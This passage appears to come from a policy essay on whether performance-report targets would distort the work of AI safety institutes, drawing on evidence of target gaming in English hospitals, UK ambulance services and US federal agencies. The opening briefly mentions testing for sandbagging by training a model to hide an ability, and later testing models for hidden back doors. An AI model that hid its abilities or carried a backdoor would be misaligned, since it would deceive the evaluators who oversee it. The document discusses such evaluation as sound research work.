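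Much risk research is closer to a coping agency's work. A manager can see that a researcher has spent six months on ideas that failed, but cannot easily tell whether they were good ideas. Some projects are easier to judge. If a team thinks it can detect sandbagging, colleagues could train an AI model to hide an ability and see whether the team finds it. As in a craft agency, they could judge the result without having followed the work. Research with no such check seems the most likely to be crowded out, because even its own managers would struggle to defend it with evidence.

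The outcome that matters most, a harm avoided, leaves an institute very little to observe, whereas the police have thousands of crimes a year to study. If nobody uses AI to make a pathogen in a given year, the institute's tests may have helped, the developer may have found the problem anyway, or nobody may have tried. Waiting longer does not help much. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 2% each year, and the institute's work cuts it to 1%. The probability of ten years without an attack would then be about 90% with the institute and 82% without it, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence that the institute had halved the risk.

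### What the distortion argument assumes

The argument that a count of reports would distort an institute's work assumes that the count covers only part of the job, that effort is limited, that somebody with power acts on the count, and that the neglected work matters more than the counted work. Each assumption is open to a serious objection.

NIST's proposed count leaves out a lot, including voluntary standards and classified findings. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the underlying mistake synecdoche, or taking a part to stand for the whole. A serious report on a new kind of AI model may require new tests, in which case counting reports also rewards some research. But this is less likely with NIST's count, because staff could reach the number with tests they already have. Officials could also add more measures. Campbell expected several imperfect indicators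 to be safer than one, though he noted that another writer doubted it. Bevan and Hood conclude from the multitask model that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones would prevent serious distortion.

The premise that effort is limited is open to question, since NIST is asking for more money and staff along with the count. With that money, the center could publish more reports and do more research. The two kinds of work may even help each other, because testers discover behaviour that researchers then try to explain. In the model, this would make γ negative. With γ at −0.5, raising the reward for reports from 0 to 1 would increase research effort from 2 to 2.67. Managers can also reduce the competition between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. UK AISI could do this more easily than the much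 smaller American center. Separate teams would still share computing power and senior staff's attention, so some competition would probably remain at both.

If nobody acts on the number, b is zero and the model gives no reason for effort to shift. Both institutes are fairly close to that position now. Later pressure would not have to involve money. Bevan and Hood list public shame or credit, job security and freedom from inspection among the possible rewards and sanctions, although whether publicity alone changes behaviour is an empirical question. People with power may also act on a number by declining to question it. *Goodhart’s law* notes that authorities who set a target often want to show success, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. NIST would have a similar motive if it used the count to justify the center's budget.

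The premise about value is the hardest to establish. Nobody has measured what an hour of research at an AI safety institute is worth compared with an hour of testing, and research could easily be worth less. Many long projects fail, while a test just before release can reveal a danger that the developer still has time to fix. If γ were 0.5 and research were worth one and a half times as much as reports, a reward for reports would still increase the total value. The reward would reduce it only if research were worth more than twice as much. Future tests depend on present research, so research may be worth more than it seems in any single year, but this does not show that its value exceeds that threshold.

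Rewarding reports can crowd out research even when staff are honest and motivated. Critics could doubt this because many people who work at these institutes could probably earn more at an AI company, and they may care more about preventing harm than about a yearly count. Bevan and Hood expect no gaming from "honest triers", who share the goals of those in charge and do not manipulate the data. But everybody in the multitask model works honestly, and the reward still reduces research. More motivated staff would keep some research going, but they would give up as much of it as less motivated staff. With no reward, doubling m from 1 to 2 would raise research effort from 0.67 to 1.33, and a reward of 1 for reports would then reduce it to 0.67 instead of to zero.

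Rewards may also change the motivation itself. Canton raises this possibility for performance pay in *Power of Incentives in Public Organizations When Employees Are Intrinsically Motivated*, and Bevan and Hood cite the argument that targets can make public-spirited people selfish by rewarding whoever produces the right figures. If a reward of 0.5 also reduced motivation, m, from 1 to 0.75, effort on research would fall to 0.17, half of what it would be if m stayed at 1. Motivation could also rise if staff took a published goal as a sign that Congress valued their work.

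Perhaps the best objection is that an institute without measures would drift too. Researchers might choose problems that impress other researchers, and managers might follow the most recent request from an official. Bevan and Hood note that public managers often welcomed targets, because without them they had to pursue conflicting, half-stated objectives and would fail whatever they did. The US center, whose name and mission have both changed since 2023, may have faced the same problem.

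A reward for measured work can correct some of this drift. Suppose staff have a motivation of 0.5 for reports and 1 for research. With γ at 0.5 and no reward, they would write no reports and put 1 unit of effort into research. A reward of 0.5 for reports would bring the effort on each to 0.67. If reports and research are equally valuable, the total value rises from 1 to 1.33. If research is worth three times as much, the total falls from 3 to 2.67, and the public would be better off without the reward.

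## Gaming of targets in hospitals and what the targets achieved

The multitask model assumes honest staff, but managers may also game a target. English hospitals provide some of the best evidence on gaming, because from 2001 a chief executive could lose their job over published waiting times. The hospitals also provide some of the best evidence that targets can help, since waits became much shorter and a study of one target found that it saved lives.

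### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior officials to ask whether Tony Blair's targets had led to the kinds of gaming Soviet factories were known for. He found signs of all three classic forms: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion.

A ratchet effect occurs when managers hold back this year to keep next year's target low. They have reason to do this if officials base each new target on the last result. A Soviet factory director who produced 125% of the plan could expect a bigger plan the following year, so a prudent one stopped at about 105%. Bevan and Hood cite research that found ratchet effects in the health service's cost targets in the 1990s.

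A threshold effect occurs when performance bunches at the required level. A target of dealing with patients within four hours gives hospital staff a strong reason to hurry somebody who has waited three hours and 50 minutes, but no reason to see somebody in one hour instead of three. The slowest hospitals may therefore improve while the fastest slip back towards the limit.

Officials who try to prevent one of these effects can make the other worse. If they set each hospital's target slightly above its last result, good hospitals cannot slip back to a common standard, but they gain a reason to hold back, because a better result would raise their next target. A single national standard removes that reason but allows good hospitals to slip back to the standard.

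Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of the goal behind it. The government wanted family doctors in England to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Blair that in many places patients could no longer book more than two days ahead, which apparently surprised him. Every recorded wait was short, but patients who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to call again nearer the time.

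The reported figures in all these cases could be accurate, unlike figures that somebody has falsified or recorded wrongly by mistake. Bevan and Hood count falsification as a kind of gaming, but an auditor can catch a false entry by checking it against other records. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the records of a surgery that refused to book ahead.

It can be hard to tell falsification from error. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some junior staff had followed established but incorrect procedures, while other changes looked deliberate. In 2002 another public auditor spot-checked 41 trusts and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

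### How hospitals met their targets

Bevan and Hood argue that anyone who runs a service by targets assumes that part of the work can stand for the whole and that gaming will be too rare or mild to matter. They think the English evidence contradicts both assumptions.

They borrow a distinction between "dials", which measure performance well, and "tin openers", which only suggest where to look. A hospital's death rate is a tin opener, because either poor care or sicker patients may explain a high rate. A waiting time looks much more like a dial.

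The official figures on waiting were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. Waits for planned treatment also fell. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

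In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency department patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. The survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, which suggests a real improvement of about eight percentage points, while the official figure rose by about 19 points over roughly the same period. Patients may misremember how long they stayed, so gaming and false records may not explain the whole difference.

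Some of the improvement came from short-term measures. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of entering, which could keep an ambulance from reaching the next emergency. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for anybody they admitted as an emergency, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

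The clearest harm came from a government target for seeing new eye patients sooner. A large hospital met it, without needing to falsify anything, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Incident forms filled in by staff showed that 25 of the affected patients had lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

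It is uncertain how common such gaming was. Bevan and Hood found signs of it at between 7% and 33% of organisations in the studies they reviewed. The lower figure comes from the three trusts out of 41 that misreported their waiting lists, and the higher from ambulance services. No auditor checked the figures systematically, and ministers had little reason to question results that made them look good. Bevan and Hood therefore could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, or to what extent worse care elsewhere had offset it.

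A minister who knew only that a hospital had met its targets could not tell whether it was a good hospital or one that had neglected everything the targets did not measure. One study of adult critical care found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their critical care.

### Did the targets shorten waits?

Waits might have fallen without the targets, since the government was also spending much more on health. To separate the effects of targets and spending, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland. The two countries had the same health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. Only England then combined strict limits on waiting with published results and the threat of dismissal. If waits would otherwise have changed in the same way in both countries,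 any difference in how they changed is the effect of the English targets.

The comparison uses hospital records from 1997 to 2004, excluding the year of the handover. It covers planned treatment, for which the English limit on waits fell in steps from 18 months to nine. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days, and the shortest waits rose by about a day.

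Most of this difference comes from a rise in Scottish waits. The study's estimates imply that the average wait rose by about eight days in Scotland and fell by about four in England. About two-thirds of the 13-day effect therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. The assumption is plausible, since Propper and colleagues note similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland. If it holds, the targets may have done more to stop waits growing than to shorten them. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the results of the comparison with Scotland depended on whether it used published or unpublished data, but that with either, the targets reduced the proportion of patients who had long waits.

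Propper and colleagues also found little sign of the harms critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, relative to Scotland, without admitting fewer emergencies or sending planned patients home sooner. Waiting times did not cluster just below the limit. The limit fell every year, so a patient left waiting just under it would soon have been at risk of exceeding the next one. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%. Among people admitted after a heart attack, they fell by 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8%.

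Hospitals manipulated the lists to some extent. Propper and colleagues compared hospitals within England by the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated in the next three months. For each extra percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients in those three months. It also removed 14 more people from its list and suspended eight more, whose waiting time then stopped counting.

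A hospital might have good reason to remove a patient from its waiting list, for instance because the patient had already had the operation elsewhere. Propper and colleagues concluded that the extra removals and suspensions were either better management of the lists or too few to affect patients' health overall. But they measured health only among patients whom hospitals treated, so they would have missed any patient whom staff wrongly removed from the list and who never had treatment.

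A study of 161 trusts, summarised in OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, is less reassuring. It found that shorter waits were associated with more readmissions. Rushed hospitals may have given worse care in ways that counting deaths within 30 days would be too crude to detect. The association could also reflect other differences between trusts, because the study did not use Scotland as a comparison.

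Hospitals also seem to have bunched at a later, fixed target. Since 2012, at least 92% of the people on a trust's waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off* reports that researchers found an unusual number of trusts right at the required level. The pattern disappeared during the pandemic, when most hospitals had no real chance of meeting the target. The researchers suspect that trusts chose patients according to the target instead of clinical need, though their study was not designed to establish motives.

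### The four-hour target and deaths

The emergency target is harder to evaluate, because it applied to every English hospital and there are no systematic records of waits from before 2004. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2007) used data from all 155 trusts with emergency departments to check whether hospitals had put less effort into unmeasured work or made waits appear shorter than they were. Waits became dramatically shorter between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted. A study like this can only find harms that appear in the data hospitals collect, so it does not rule out the ambulance delays that Bevan and Hood describe.

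*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found side effects, but also a much larger benefit. It studied 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in any week was fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from a typical visit.

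Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the bunching in waiting times: the number of patients leaving spikes just before four hours and drops sharply afterwards. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times outside the range from three hours to six hours 40 minutes, then used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in that range without the target. The estimates suggest that the target shortened the average wait by 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those whom staff got out before four hours instead of after.

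Gruber and colleagues then estimated the target's effect on deaths among these patients. Those who left just before four hours included both patients who would have left by then anyway and patients whom staff had hurried. The researchers calculated the death rate they would expect for this mixture without the target, and compared it with the actual rate. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower than expected. After a year the reduction was about 3%. The 2023 journal version reports the same figures of 21 minutes and 14%.

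The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and the probability of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12% above what it would have been without the target. These extra admissions did not lead to noticeably more procedures or longer stays, so many of them were probably made just to meet the target. The government still paid hospitals for each one. Assuming the benefit lasts only a year, Gruber and colleagues put the cost of each year of life saved at about $43,000.

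Shorter waits seem to have saved more lives than the extra admissions did. Waits and deaths both fell more among patients with more serious diagnoses, but admissions rose no more for them than for other patients. When wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove the cause.

Their result also depends on the patients whom staff hurried being similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how many came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, and if this affected the result, it would make the estimated benefit too small. But the method only measures the effect of the four-hour limit in hospitals as they were in 2011 to 2013, so it cannot show what hospitals gave up to pay for the extra staff and computer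 systems they had introduced to meet the target.

Kelman and Friedman found no side effects, but Gruber and colleagues found extra admissions. The different years and the fines may explain some of this conflict. Gruber and colleagues also had more detailed patient records, which may have let them detect something that Kelman and Friedman could not. The spike at four hours is a clear threshold effect, and admitting patients to stop the clock is output distortion. Yet fewer patients died, so evidence of gaming is not enough to show that a target did more harm than good.

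### Mid Staffordshire and the veterans' waiting lists

Hospitals can improve on average while care at some of them is terrible. At Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust in the English Midlands, staff left patients in soiled bedding and without help to eat or drink. The hospital inspectorate published an investigation in 2009, and the barrister Robert Francis led two official inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013.

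The four-hour target contributed to the problems in the emergency department. The inspectorate found that doctors sometimes had to leave seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were about to exceed the limit. Receptionists with no medical training judged how urgent each case was. A nurse told Francis that senior colleagues had pressured staff to record false times, so the department had both output distortion and falsification.

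In 2013 Francis blamed the failure partly on a focus on access targets, but also on the trust's efforts to balance its budget and to become a foundation trust, a status that brings more independence. The trust had cut staff to save money. Its ratings were not always good either, and in 2004 it fell from three stars to none. Francis warned that the death statistics could not support any estimate of needless deaths, such as the 400 to 1,200 that newspapers often reported.

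The failures at Mid Staffordshire are consistent with the findings of Gruber and colleagues, who estimated the target's average effect across England several years later. Francis investigated a single trust because its care had failed. The four-hour limit could have saved lives at most hospitals and still done harm at one with too few staff to meet it safely.

At American veterans' hospitals, the main problem was falsification. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted patients to get an appointment within 14 days. In 2014, after a doctor alleged that the Phoenix hospital was keeping secret waiting lists, the department's inspector general checked the records of 226 new patients. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the real average was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list.

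One common trick was to change the start date of the wait. A scheduler would find the next free appointment, offer it to the patient, and then record it as the date the patient had wanted. This made a wait of several months appear as zero days. The department considered reported waits, among other factors, when it awarded bonuses and pay rises to the hospital's leaders.

The department then audited its hospitals and clinics across the country. In interviews, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient asked for. The audit also found that complicated rules had confused staff, so some of the errors were probably honest. It found too few appointments at the hospitals to meet the 14-day target. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned in May. In August the inspector general identified 28 patients in Phoenix who had suffered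 clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

Gwyn Bevan later argued that targets with sanctions can work if they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of his research, gives hospital waits as an example. But the Phoenix case suggests that waits are easy to manipulate if the people under pressure to shorten them also keep the records and can choose when a wait starts.

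### Eight reports a year

NIST's proposed target for the US center, eight published test reports on frontier models in 2027, is in one way safer than a waiting-time target, because anybody could count the reports and it would be hard to invent one. The center would also face much weaker sanctions than English hospitals did. But long waits are themselves bad for patients, so hospitals could save lives by shortening waits even while gaming the four-hour limit. A report does good only if it contains information people need and they use it. The success of hospital targets is therefore weak evidence that a target for reports would work.

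The center's total would depend on what it counted as a report, which might include a four-page summary, an update to an old study, or a joint study that UK AISI also counted as its own. It would also depend on how the center defined "frontier." A strict definition might exclude open-weight models because they trail the best closed ones, while a loose one might include every minor new version. If managers settled these questions in September, when they knew how many reports they still needed, they could reach eight without doing any more work.

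Reporting mandates could distort an institute's output in several ways. Suppose staff tested one model for hidden back doors and for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could publish the results in one report or three. Three reports might reach the right readers sooner, but nobody would have to weigh the dangers against each other. Staff might also choose to test open-weight models because they are easier to obtain. This would be reasonable if those models posed the greatest risk, but a distortion if staff would otherwise have tested a more dangerous closed model.

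A threshold effect would mean that staff stop publishing once they reach the target of eight reports. If they finished a ninth in September 2027, it would add nothing to that year's target, but holding it until October would let it count towards the ten due in the 2028 financial year. In the meantime, people using the AI model would not know about its weaknesses. But stopping at eight could be good for research. In the multitask model every additional report earns a reward, whereas under this target the ninth earns nothing, so staff could spend the rest of the year on work that isn't counted.

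The center might also hold back because of the ratchet effect. If it published 12 reports in its first year, Congress might expect 12 in the second without the extra money. NIST has reduced this risk by forecasting numbers up to 2031, but it could revise them in its annual budget request.

These are all hypothetical, because Congress has not adopted the target. Each would leave signs in the center's records, though those signs could also have innocent explanations.

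| What staff might do | Evidence that would suggest it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Split one study into several reports | Reports that share the same test runs, dates and staff, with fewer tests in each than before | Urgent findings came out first |
| Prefer easily accessible models | A rising share of open-weight models, without more requests to companies or more refusals | Open-weight models had become more dangerous |
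| Hold a finished report until October | Longer gaps between final draft and publication in late summer, mainly in years when the center had already met its target | A developer needed time to fix a flaw |
| Hold back to keep later targets low | Planned reports cancelled once the center reached its target, with no change in staff or budget | Newer models took longer to test |
| Stretch the definition of a report or a frontier model | Changes to the definition late in the financial year | A developer released something that did not fit the old definition |

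To use this evidence, an evaluator would need similar records from before the target took effect. Otherwise, a large share of open-weight models in 2027 might reflect what the center had always done.

Gaming would be very hard to detect from the US center's annual totals. Gruber and colleagues could see a spike at four hours because they had data on 24.7 million visits, and the researchers who studied the 18-week target could compare many trusts, but the US center would produce only one total a year. If the totals matched NIST's forecast every year, that could mean that NIST had forecast well or that staff had stopped each year once they reached the target.

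## Whether reporting without penalties changes behaviour

Most of the evidence on hospital targets comes from regimes in which a manager could be fired or a hospital could lose money over a bad number. An AI institute may only have to file a report. Ambulance services in the United Kingdom allow a comparison of the two situations, because all four nations adopted the same target but only England punished services for missing it. American agencies have filed performance reports since 2000 with few penalties, and researchers have asked agency managers whether they use the numbers.

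### Ambulances in four nations

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares how ambulance services in the four UK nations performed against a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls within eight minutes. Category A calls are those that may involve an immediate threat to life.

| Nation | Deadline for reaching 75% | Category A calls reached within eight minutes | Consequence of missing the target |
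|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2001 | 75% or more on average from 2003 | A low public star rating, with managers' jobs at risk |
| Wales | 2001 | Under 60% | An easier target |
| Northern Ireland | 2005 | 51% in 2005–06 | No public ranking |
| Scotland | 2007–08 | Under 60% from 2004 | No public ranking |

England's history suggests that publishing the figures was not enough. Its ambulance services began reporting against the target in 1998–99, but in 2000–01 only three of 32 trusts met it. The government then added ambulance trusts to the star ratings, and in 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met the target. London's service, which had been one of the slowest, improved from 40% to 75.1%.

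Wales published its figures every year too. When its service missed the 75% target, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those as well. In England, any trust below 65% would have received zero stars.

Wales is the fairest comparison with England, since Scotland and Northern Ireland had later deadlines. Money does not seem to explain the gap, because the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services and still performed worse. Differences in how the two nations classified calls do not seem to explain it either, since Welsh auditors calculated that English rules would have added only 0.6% to the number of category A calls in Wales. The Welsh service had old ambulances, inflexible shifts and weak management, but some English services had started with similar problems and fixed them.

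English trusts improved much less on work that mattered less to their rating. The ratings did not include the share of less urgent calls that ambulances reached within eight minutes, and in every year only one trust reached 75% of them in that time. Trusts were also supposed to reach 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in the countryside, but this target counted for little in the rating for most of the period. The number of trusts that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to seven in 2004–05. This looks like crowding out, although rising demand could have had the same effect.

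### Public shame and lost jobs

In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with zero stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Bevan and Hamblin think the star ratings worked because they damaged reputations, but acknowledge that researchers still need to separate the effect of that damage from the effect of the dismissals.

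An American experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin by their deaths and complications, and publicised the results. Managers at a second set of hospitals received a private report, and a third set received nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. They acted because they were worried about their reputations. Their managers had not expected to lose patients to better hospitals, and the hospitals did not.

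New York publishes death rates after heart surgery. The hospitals that improved were mostly those the state had named as unusually bad, and mediocre ones largely ignored the data. Scotland published death and readmission rates for its hospitals but avoided presenting them as a league table, and hospital staff rarely used the data.

Hibbard concluded from her research that a reporting system needs four features to change behaviour. It has to rank organisations, reach a wide audience, be easy for the public to understand, and be followed by later reports that show who has improved. An annual report on an AI institute could easily have the last three, but each government has only one such institute to rank.

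### Altered response times

The pressure on English ambulance services also led some of them to alter their records. Health inspectors found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. When the inspectors reanalysed the data from every service, they found such changes at around a third of them. The number of calls normally falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but in the altered records it dropped suddenly just after eight minutes. Some odd patterns had innocent causes. For example, one service's data had spikes at every full minute because staff had rounded the times.

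The inspectors estimated that corrections raised a trust's result by at most 6%, while some trusts had improved by as much as 20% since 1999. Even if every English trust had inflated its figure by six percentage points, the true English average would have been about 69%, well above the Welsh figure.

Vague definitions may have been a bigger problem than false response times. Trusts decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening (category A), and the share they put in that category varied fivefold. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hamblin could not show that faster responses had saved lives. They wanted services to report how often a patient's heart started beating again after a cardiac arrest, which would have been much harder to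 improve by altering recorded times.

The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Inspectors had already identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Bevan and Hamblin conclude that people probably won't take a system seriously if it gives them no reason to game it. They would keep targets, but they think governments should build checks against gaming into the system from the start, which England had failed to do.

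### Filing numbers and using them

The position of American federal agencies is much closer to that of an institute that only has to report. Neither GPRA nor PART imposed automatic penalties, so managers could treat both as paperwork.

The public administration scholars Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu distinguish between "purposeful" and "passive" use of performance data. Managers at the US center would be using data purposefully if they saw that biological tests were taking twice as long as planned and moved staff to help, and passively if they reworded next year's goal because a template required it. Writing for Brookings in 2016, Moynihan and Lavertu reported that in two surveys of federal managers, involvement in GPRA or PART had little direct connection to purposeful use and was more strongly associated with passive use.

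Pressure from OMB may have been counterproductive. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2011) reported that managers whose programmes received more attention from OMB seemed to use data less to solve problems and manage staff. Perhaps compliance took time away from improving the programmes. Alternatively, OMB may have paid more attention to programmes that were already badly run.

By contrast, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found that GPRA was fairly strongly associated with greater use of performance data, including for setting priorities and allocating resources. It also found a large effect from leaders' commitment to achieving results. Both sets of findings are correlations, so neither shows whether GPRA caused any change.

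The evidence is better for the 2010 Act and its quarterly reviews. *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (Moynihan and Kroll, 2016) compared managers who were more and less involved in these routines. In an early version of the paper, *A Performance Management Reform That Works?*, the routines seemed to increase the use of data in substantive decisions, whereas the same approach had found no such effect for earlier reforms. The analysis allowed for differences between agencies, but the result could still reflect differences between managers, since those who like data may be more likely to get involved.

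If the reviews changed behaviour, the effect took a long time to appear across the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, combines managers' answers to 11 questions into an index of how much they use performance data, from 1 (no use) to 5 (very great use). In GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021), the index was 3.46 in 2007, 3.41 in 2013 and 3.39 in 2017, then rose to 3.64 in 2020. In 2017, six years after the Act became law, managers therefore reported slightly less use of data than they had before it. Yet by 2017 GAO had also found that managers reported more use where their programmes faced regular reviews. The reviews may have worked but reached too few programmes to raise the average.

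Scores rose at 16 of the 24 agencies in 2020. The increase may partly reflect the pandemic, because GAO ran the survey between July and December that year, when many managers probably had new reasons to follow data closely. Only 56% of the managers surveyed responded, and they were describing their own behaviour. GAO was still citing this survey when it reviewed the subject again in July 2026.

That review, GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), credited the reporting laws with increasing agencies' use of data. It also found that many programmes still tracked money spent and people served instead of results, and that Congress and the administration often lacked the evidence to improve programmes or decide where to spend money. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget campaign group, recalls an early warning that GPRA would remain "largely a paper exercise" unless results were tied more closely to funding.

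PART scores had some connection to funding. The political scientists John Gilmour and David Lewis compared them with the budgets that President Bush proposed for 234 programmes in the 2004 financial year. Programmes with better scores tended to do better, but the relationship weakened once Gilmour and Lewis took political support into account, and it held only in departments traditionally associated with the Democrats. In a study of the President's proposals for the following year, they found that scores affected small and medium-sized programmes but not large ones. Congress could ignore the proposals in both years. The finding about size still matters for an AI institute, because a small programme with few political defenders may be easier to reward or punish than a large one.

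The officials who run a reporting system can also neglect it. Congress strengthened the rules for performance reviews in 2024. GAO asked OMB in December 2025 and again in March 2026 how it was carrying out the new law. By June, OMB had not provided the information.

### A small average effect

Gerrish (2016), in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies to test whether performance management improves services, which surveys of managers cannot show. He concluded that it has a small average effect. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) reports that the effect was positive, but that Gerrish regarded the effect of measurement alone as negligible. Systems that followed good management practice did two to three times as well as the average system. Good practice included training, support from leaders, a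 close connection to the organisation's mission, and voluntary participation.

The last of these is awkward for anyone designing a performance reporting mandate, because a mandate is not voluntary. A compulsory system could let an institute choose its own measures, but Gerrish's average does not show that this would be enough.

The estimates behind the average also vary a lot. Gerrish found 24,737 records and judged only 49 studies good enough to include. Each study contributed about 45 estimates on average, and estimates from the same study are not independent evidence. The studies covered fields such as policing, health care and social services, where results are usually easier to measure than in research on AI risk. The policy area seemed to matter less than how managers ran the system, which is mildly encouraging for an AI institute, although the evidence doesn't come from one.

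Graham Smith, John Halligan and Monir Mir reached a more pessimistic conclusion in an Australian study. They followed nine government organisations over seven years to see whether those that missed a target did better afterwards, and found little or no effect, according to the summary in ANZSOG's *Does performance measurement improve public sector performance?* (2021). Only large organisations that delivered services and were used to working with numbers tended to improve somewhat after a poor result. Most pressures inside organisations encouraged them to avoid measurement, and the only potentially effective counterweight was review by outsiders such as audit offices.

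*Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, an evidence review for the Public Policy Institute for Wales, which advised the Welsh government, was more favourable. It found that performance management can improve services and benefit the people who use them. The most effective measures seemed to be those imposed on front-line organisations, as long as there were enough similar organisations to compete with and learn from each other. Unlike English ambulance services, a country's only AI institute does not meet that condition.

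Gerrish's results suggest that training and committed leaders help too, so the ambulance figures don't show that only punishment works. Ambulance services already knew what the government wanted and mostly had to reorganise to provide it. Staff at an AI institute may not know which tests will prove useful, and threatening them would not help them find out.

### Which consequences the AI institutes face

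If Congress required an annual report from the US center and then ignored it, GPRA's history suggests that staff would spend time choosing goals they could easily meet and explaining small shortfalls, but would otherwise work as before. This would be wasteful but would barely distort the testing.

Appropriators could change this without writing any penalty into law. The increase NIST has requested would make up almost 60% of the center's budget. If Congress granted it and expected eight reports in return, managers would know they could lose more than half of their money if they failed to produce them. Gilmour and Lewis's finding about small programmes suggests this fear would be reasonable. For now the pressure is weak, because the House committee did not adopt the eight-report count.

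Neither government has published a rule that ties a director's job to a performance measure, whereas English chief executives could see which numbers might get them dismissed. No statute protects the US center, so its leaders may have more reason to worry about displeasing the Commerce Secretary or the White House than about publishing seven reports instead of eight. That worry could also distort their choices, but a better indicator would not prevent it.

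British ministers could also create pressure informally. In GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026), former American officials and other specialists said that goals shared between agencies made the most progress when senior leaders paid attention to them. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may bring it closer to the Prime Minister's staff. If those staff asked every month how many models the institute had tested, its managers would probably pay attention to that number even if nobody published it.

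Publicity may be the most important consequence for both institutes, because they compete with AI companies for staff. English hospitals with low star ratings told researchers that the ratings made recruiting harder. A good researcher could decide to work elsewhere after reading in the press that an institute had tested half as many models as the year before, even if each test had been much more thorough.

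Bad publicity could also make the institutes more dependent on developers. Unlike an ambulance service, which could improve its figures without anyone's permission, an institute needs developers to give it access to their models. If journalists and legislators watched the number of pre-release tests, a company could embarrass an institute by withholding a model, and the institute would have more reason to accept restrictive terms or soften a finding to regain access.

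People who read the numbers may also misunderstand them. In a Danish experiment described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, 1,784 people looked at data on complications after hip operations and judged which of two hospitals had done better. Respondents could identify the better one when the hospitals were labelled "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", but many got it wrong when the labels were "public" and "private", apparently because they already believed that private hospitals were safer. Members of Congress who already think AI testing is vital might likewise interpret a total of six reports differently from those who think it burdens industry.

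For now, reporting mandates seem more likely to waste both institutes' time than to distort their work, since no legislator appears to be judging either one by a count. The risk of gaming would grow if that changed, and the ambulance services suggest how quickly gaming could start. An institute's managers could also make the numbers useful without outside pressure, by reviewing their own data every quarter to learn which tests were slow or uninformative. Staff would have less reason to game figures that nobody used to judge them.

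### The cost of reporting for a small body

A report takes time to write even if nobody reads it. Staff have to agree the goals, collect the data, draft the text, get approval and answer questions whether the body employs 40 people or 4,000, and a small body has fewer people to share the work.

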